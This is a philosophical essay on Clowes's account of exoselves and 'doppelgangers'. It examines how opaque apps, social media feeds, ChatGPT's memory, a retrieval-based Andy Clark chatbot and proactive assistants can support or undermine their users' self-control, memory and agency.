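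In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, Andrada also allows for conscious attention within extended routines and questions the close link other writers draw between attention and effort. If she is right, Clark's dilemma is much weaker, because Otto could look critically at a page of his notebook while the notebook remained part of his mind.

Clowes thinks Palermos is on the right track but too concerned with beliefs, when the coherence of the whole agent is at stake. His main reply to the objection is that memory is the wrong standard for self-regulation. Automatic trust suits recalling an address or hammering in a nail, but someone deciding whether to keep a resolution has to step back from what she is doing, and a tool that extends this activity has to let her do so. People have also never regulated themselves entirely inside their heads. They know that they have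 broken a resolution partly because they told a friend about it, and the friend may remind them. Such supports are easy to see, and Clowes suspects that aids to self-control whose changes are hard to notice are new.

Clowes also concedes that people can learn to live with systems they don't understand through epistemic feelings, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue or that an answer can't be right. Someone who pays attention to how an app prompts her may develop a sense of how it works and be able to adjust to it. Such feelings give some protection, but a feeling that something is wrong doesn't identify the cause, as the user of the MamboBot found, and a slow enough change may not produce the feeling at all.

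### Opacity, control or purpose?

Cloud-Otto can't see how the app works, he can't correct it, and it no longer serves his purpose. Of these three problems, Clowes emphasizes the opacity most. He doesn't vary the example to test this, so the following variations and the verdicts on them are not his.

Suppose first that the upgrade never happens. WeGo's code is secret, and Cloud-Otto couldn't find out how the app orders his outings even if he tried, but it keeps taking him round his ten places. The app is as opaque as the one in the original story, yet there is little reason to call it a doppelganger, because it does what he wants, as a healthy memory does. Its opacity puts him at risk of losing control of his life, since he would have no warning if the company changed the app, but he hasn't lost control yet.

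Now suppose WeGo is open. Before anything changes, it shows him a full-screen, plain description of the new list, with a button for keeping the old one. Given his memory, he might need to see this more than once. If he presses the button, his outings go on as before. If he is curious about what tourists like and accepts the new list, he may still spend every day at the Empire State Building, which would be strange but his own choice.

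An app that is open about what it does can still take control away from Cloud-Otto. If the message has no button to stop the app, and he depends on the app too heavily to give it up, he knows what is happening but can't prevent it. He has less say over his own life, but he no longer mistakes the app for part of himself and can see it as something separate that has power over him.

So opacity isn't enough to make a doppelganger. The app harms Cloud-Otto because its purpose changes, the harm continues because he lacks effective control, and he goes on treating the app as his own because it is opaque. Clowes comes close to this view at the end of his paper, where he says that the real limit on exoselves is people's ability to regulate and take control of the technology. But his notion of reflective transparency doesn't separate seeing how a system works from being able to adjust it. An argument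 based on purpose and control also has less trouble with brains, since a memory that works out of sight but serves its owner is like the secret app that keeps to the list. The control has to be usable, though. Cloud-Otto lacked effective control even though he could have opted out all along and the company did write to him.

A system's purpose can change without the malice of the literary double. WeGo's makers presumably just wanted subscriptions. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink list manipulation and agency as separate concerns in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*. That distinction fits the example, because Cloud-Otto can lose control of his days even if nobody set out to control them.

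### StayFocusd and Kids Place

In *Immaterial engagement*, Clowes (2018) argues against the view that the internet simply damages people's ability to concentrate and plan. Some of the evidence for that view came from laboratory studies by Ophir and colleagues, in which people who often used several media at once were worse at ignoring distractions. Clowes replies that this is only a correlation, since distractible people may be more likely to multitask, and that some later studies failed to reproduce the result.

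Clowes gives StayFocusd, an extension for the Chrome browser, as an example of a helpful tool. He gave it a list of sites unrelated to his work, including Facebook and the *Guardian*, and set a daily time limit. When the time runs out, it closes the page and displays a message. StayFocusd blocks what he wants at that moment to enforce what he decided earlier, and he considers it part of his extended mechanisms of self-control. WeGo, by contrast, never gets in Cloud-Otto's way, so a lack of friction is not evidence that a tool serves its user's interests.

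Clowes also runs an app called Kids Place on his young son's tablet, which blocks Minecraft before school and after 8:30 in the evening. The app is much like StayFocusd. The main difference is that the father sets the rules, and the son only dimly knows what they are. Clowes finds it hard to argue that the arrangement contributes directly to the boy's agency, though he hopes it will help the boy develop self-control later. A Fitbit, by contrast, can support planning because its owner can revise the daily target as well as try to meet it.

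### Skills and life stories

Clowes derives the need for reflective transparency from self-regulation, only one of his three routes to an exoself, but he ends by applying it to exoselves in general. The requirement is too strict for skills, because skilled control of a tool evidently doesn't require understanding how the tool works. The architect probably has no idea how her design software calculates a curve. The potter in Clowes's 2018 paper may be unable to describe in detail what she does, but she can still shape the clay as she wishes.

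A weaker rule would be easier to defend. It would let a tool become part of someone through a skill or a life story without supporting their self-government, as long as the tool didn't undermine that self-government. Clowes has a reason to accept this rule, because he thinks strong agency is central to being a person, so anything that destroyed it would also destroy the person who had the skill or story. The architect's software would then qualify as long as it drew what she intended, but it would stop qualifying if an update began to steer her towards one supplier's windows and she couldn't tell.

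The same rule is harder to apply to life stories. A person doesn't need to know how her photo archive sorts her pictures. But if it stopped showing her any from the years of her first marriage, she might still make plans and keep to them as well as before while her idea of her own past became less and less accurate. A test of self-government would miss this because the problem is the accuracy of her life story.

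## What changes when AI systems curate a profile or act for a person?

The AI in Clowes's 2020 paper mostly sorts things. It orders the posts in a news feed and picks old photos for people to look at again. Clowes thinks that services of this kind, which he calls Cloud-Tech, tend to become doppelgangers because they often combine four properties:

- *Personalization*: each user sees something different, because the service uses stored data about them.
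- *Autonomy*: AI routines choose, guide and nudge without anyone directing them at the time.
- *Social entanglement*: what the service does for one user depends partly on what other users do.
- *Reflective opacity*: users can't easily find out how the service works or why it works that way.

### Talia's feed and photo reminders

When Talia, the Lisbon tour guide, opens Facebook, she sees a list of stories, events and friends that nobody else sees. Facebook builds the list from her personal details, her past activity, data from other systems, and the kinds of stories and the people she has shown interest in. Her phone's "remember the day" reminders show her photos from the same date in earlier years. According to Clowes, they favour photos that attracted attention at the time, usually from her friends. A picture of a beach party that her friends liked is more likely to reappear than one of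 her grandmother's kitchen that they ignored.

Clowes concludes that Talia's friends have become part of the process by which she remembers or forgets an event. He calls this a bias, in a neutral sense, and doesn't think it is enough to make the system alien to her. That seems right, since families have always decided together which stories to retell. But the couple who pieced together their honeymoon in conversation could hear each other shaping the memory. Talia's friends don't know that they are editing her memories, and she can't tell which friends did so.

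Heersmink has argued that people shouldn't interfere with one another's distributed minds and selves. Clowes replies that social media users can hardly avoid it, because liking a friend's photo can change what that friend sees later.

Clowes also reconsiders Sterelny's condition of individualization in light of the feed, having said earlier that online services readily meet it. A cook who sharpens his knives to suit his way of cooking presumably knows what he is doing and why, whereas Talia's feed adapts to her by recording what she does, whether or not she wants it to. Clowes thinks her ability to regulate herself may suffer where the feed has adapted in ways she hasn't noticed or can't control.

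Clowes gives several possible reasons why the algorithms are opaque. They may be too complex to understand, perhaps even for their designers. Companies may be protecting their property or have built the interface to hide manipulation. A company can't explain a rule it doesn't understand, though it can publish one it has kept secret. A setting that let Talia exclude a person or a year from her reminders would help her in any of these cases, which is another reason to put control ahead of explanation.

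Clowes thinks the internet can support exoselves but has "deep tendencies" towards producing doppelgangers, and that the real limit is people's ability to regulate the technology. He doesn't estimate how many services already produce doppelgangers, and Talia is invented, so her case isn't evidence of how often this happens.

### How strong is hidden influence?

As evidence that a feed can affect its users, Clowes cites an experiment by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014), *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. It covered 689,003 Facebook users, who didn't know they were taking part. For a week in January 2012, the researchers withheld some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, but the difference was about one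 word in a thousand. The largest effect in the study was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Clowes writes that the change altered users' moods, but the study doesn't establish this, because the researchers only counted words, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may write more soberly out of tact.

Later experiments changed feeds for longer or more selectively, with the users' consent. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues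 moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. This changed users' warmth towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

We can learn little from these results about Cloud-Otto, whose app replaced his favourite places with a tourist attraction. The experiments tested for changes in what people wrote, thought or felt. The app changed how Cloud-Otto spent his days by changing a list, but his opinions stayed the same, so a survey of them would have found no effect.

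### Clowes's later work on AI

Clowes has since returned to these problems with Andrada and Smart in *Varieties of Transparency*, which connects the two kinds of transparency with two kinds of agency. Basic agency is the capacity to act, which calls for tools that people can use without having to think about them. Strong agency calls for tools that their users can examine and adjust. The paper recommends that AI systems in constant use offer some of both kinds of transparency, and gives Facebook's ranking algorithm as an example of a system that is easy to use but very hard to see into or customize.

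They also add a kind of transparency that the 2020 paper lacks, about how a tool affects its user's abilities. Heavy use of satellite navigation can change how well people find their own way, and most users can't tell whether this has happened to them. Talia might fully control her map and still be losing her knowledge of Lisbon, in which case settings alone wouldn't protect her.

In their chapter on the ethics of the extended mind, Clowes and colleagues consider who may change or read an external part of someone's mind. If an intruder alters the museum's address in Otto's notebook while he sleeps, this changes one of Otto's beliefs. A rule against all such changes without consent would also stop a company from fixing a bug in an app that supplies facts about women's basketball unless its users agreed, because the fix would change what they believe. Yet the users would presumably want the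 bug fixed. Clowes and colleagues add that asking users first would require the company to know how to contact them, which would somewhat reduce their privacy.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because an app can display a permission request without identifying who is holding the phone. A sensible rule would let companies make repairs that help a tool do what its user already wants, but require consent for changes to the tool's purpose. Under this rule, the basketball fix wouldn't need consent, but Cloud-Otto's new list would. Security updates are harder, since a user who refuses one may be left with an app that no longer works or is easy to break into.

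Privacy raises a similar problem. If Otto kept his notes online, anyone with access to them could read some of his beliefs. Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind a resource extends should have access to it. Clowes and colleagues object that a storage company couldn't follow this rule without finding out which files were parts of people's minds, which would require watching people closely. A company could avoid this by treating every private file as off limits. Their other example, which is more worrying for AI, is an imaginary firm called Mass Analytica. It removes the names from its users' notes but can still train a system on them to predict how susceptible types of voters are to political influence, and use the results on some of the same people.

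On agency, Clowes and colleagues describe someone who gives up takeaway food while relying on an assistant that has learned from years of orders. The assistant keeps showing offers and pictures of a forbidden chicken dish, and eventually a pizza arrives that nobody ordered. Frankfurt's account of persons helps explain the problem. A record of behaviour shows which desires someone acted on, but not which of them she wishes she didn't have. Judged only by her purchases, a smoker who was desperate to stop would look like an enthusiast. Clowes and colleagues don't conclude that such systems must weaken agency, since people also use trackers to set goals and change their habits. A goal entered in a tracker provides at least some information about who its user wants to be.

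### Digital Andy

A system can also speak in a person's voice. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions as Andy Clark. An earlier project had imitated Daniel Dennett by training a language model further on his writings. Digital Andy leaves the model as it is and looks things up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation:

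1. The developers extracted the text of 58 of Clark's publications, including seven books, and removed notes, figures and reference lists. This left about 980,000 words.
2. They divided the text in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections.
3. A separate model turned each piece into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers. Pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developers stored the pieces and their vectors in an online database.
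4. When someone asks a question, an app has the same model turn it into a vector and compares it with the stored ones. The distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The app retrieves the 20 nearest paragraphs or the five nearest sections.
5. The app puts these passages and the question into a prompt that tells the language model to use them, along with an instruction to impersonate Clark. The model, a version of GPT-3.5 in the tests, writes the answer.

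The authors asked 20 questions about Clark's work under four conditions. In two, the app retrieved paragraphs or sections. In the other two, it retrieved nothing, and the model was told either to be a helpful assistant, which is a standard instruction, or to impersonate Clark. The standard version didn't recognize Clark's term "wideware" and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. Both retrieval versions answered correctly. To the authors' surprise, so did the version that was only told to impersonate Clark. The authors took one answer per question and judged the quality informally themselves, so the test shows what the system can do but doesn't measure its performance.

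The two ways of dividing the text differed more on a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. Only dividing it into paragraphs produced an answer that he had a cat, because the top result was then a paragraph from a 2003 book that mentions Lolo. The vector for a whole section reflects so much other material that a passing mention of a cat hardly affects it.

Smart and colleagues then ask whether the database extends the language model as Otto's notebook extends him. One difficulty is that the database may be redundant. The model's training had evidently covered a good deal about Clark, whereas Otto's brain no longer holds the address. They reply that having another way to do something doesn't change how one actually did it. Someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper, even if she could have done it in her head. So the database counts as an extension only if the model uses what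 the app retrieves, and there is some evidence that it does. When the model was tested on the Dark Room Problem (why a brain that tries to avoid surprises doesn't make its owner sit in a dark room), its answer included the link to Clark's theory of the predicting brain when it had retrieved passages to draw on, but not when it had none.

The other difficulty is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's language model never decides to search. The app takes the question, finds the passages, sends them to the model and collects the answer. It would make as much sense to call the model part of the app's extended system as to call the app part of the model's, so the paper concludes that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended AI system. According to a note, the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters and the views expressed are Smart's, so the conclusion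 isn't evidence of what Clowes thinks. The conclusion also depends on the design. Some newer models start a search themselves when they are likely to answer badly from memory, and the paper accepts that the problem doesn't arise for them.

The paper doesn't address whether Digital Andy extends the real Andy Clark. Clowes's 2020 test suggests that it doesn't. Clark wrote the stored text, so it meets the old condition of past endorsement about as well as Otto's notebook does. But the chatbot helps him remember his life, practise a skill or govern himself only if he uses it. When other people question it, it is closer to an avatar that someone else operates.

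If Clark came to rely on the app, say to draft replies to students, the retrieved paragraphs would be his in a way that the sentences around them were not. The app can list the passages it used for an answer, which is the kind of reflective transparency Clowes asks for. Clark would need that list because the search ignores dates and could return a view he has since revised.

The case is less clear when a system supplies words as its user speaks. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine someone who can't find the word for what is wrong with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. A model trained on the speaker's emails and papers could suggest the word too. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo cite Clowes's 2020 paper to support the point that smooth use no longer shows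 that a tool is responding only to its user. In their example, a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's movements may feel like a perfect extension of her arm even though it is partly playing the shot.

### Assistants that act first

An assistant that acts before its user asks has more influence than one that finishes a sentence. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, use "interception" for the way generative AI anticipates people's initiatives. One of their examples is Apple's plan for a version of Siri that could use someone's calendar, email and location to tell her when to leave for a meeting. She would no longer have to find the address and copy it into a map. This would spare her distractions, but Schiller and colleagues think it would also change her practical involvement in connecting her digital and physical surroundings. On Clowes's view, losing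 these steps would also mean losing chances to notice a mistake.

Schiller and colleagues instead regard the self as a continuing process of relating to other people and things, without well-defined boundaries. They therefore ask how an assistant changes this process rather than whether it is part of someone. They discuss a proposal by Gabriel and colleagues that an assistant should act in line with its user's expectations by avoiding actions that would surprise the user. This is a weak safeguard. The Empire State Building never surprised Cloud-Otto, and the dieter's history makes another takeaway predictable.

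An agency problem like Digital Andy's arises when an assistant decides what to look up and when, because its user then receives information that something else has collected. Smart and colleagues consider a similar case in which a helper named George consults the notebook for Otto. They allow that George might still belong to Otto's extended mind if he acted on Otto's requests or anticipated his needs. So it may not matter much who starts the search, provided the search serves Otto's purposes and he can stop it.

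An assistant that carries out whole tasks may not be a candidate for an exoself. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, use the term "AI extender" for a device that isn't autonomous and works only as part of a system with its user. A delivery robot doesn't qualify because it is autonomous. Similarly, an agent that books a flight while its user sleeps is more like a travel agent than a notebook, because it acts without the user's involvement.

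The distinction affects who is to blame. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruiter who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate unfairly between candidates. We would suspect the developer if the system is a tool, but the biased decisions look like Janet's if it is part of her mind. Clowes's 2020 argument suggests, though the chapter doesn't say so, that the system was never part of Janet if she could neither see nor correct the bias. She would still be responsible for relying on it.

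ChatGPT's memory is a practical case for the test. In April 2025, OpenAI extended it to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved facts. Users could read the list, delete entries and switch off either kind of memory, but they couldn't see everything the system took from old conversations. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a sign in the background for Half Moon Bay, a town he had mentioned in earlier chats.

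For most people, this memory wouldn't meet Clowes's first condition, which is that it make a major contribution to a life story, a skill or self-government. Remembering that someone is vegetarian doesn't do that. But a woman who had talked through every important decision with the chatbot for two years might depend on it to recall what she had resolved and why. The test would then be whether she could find out which old conversations were shaping its advice, correct a conclusion that no longer fitted her, and tell if an update had changed what the advice was for. The saved list does fairly well on the first two. The rest of the memory does worse, because she can switch it off but can't correct an inference she never sees. Willison could spot the sign in his picture, but she might not notice that a piece of advice drew on something she said during a bad month.
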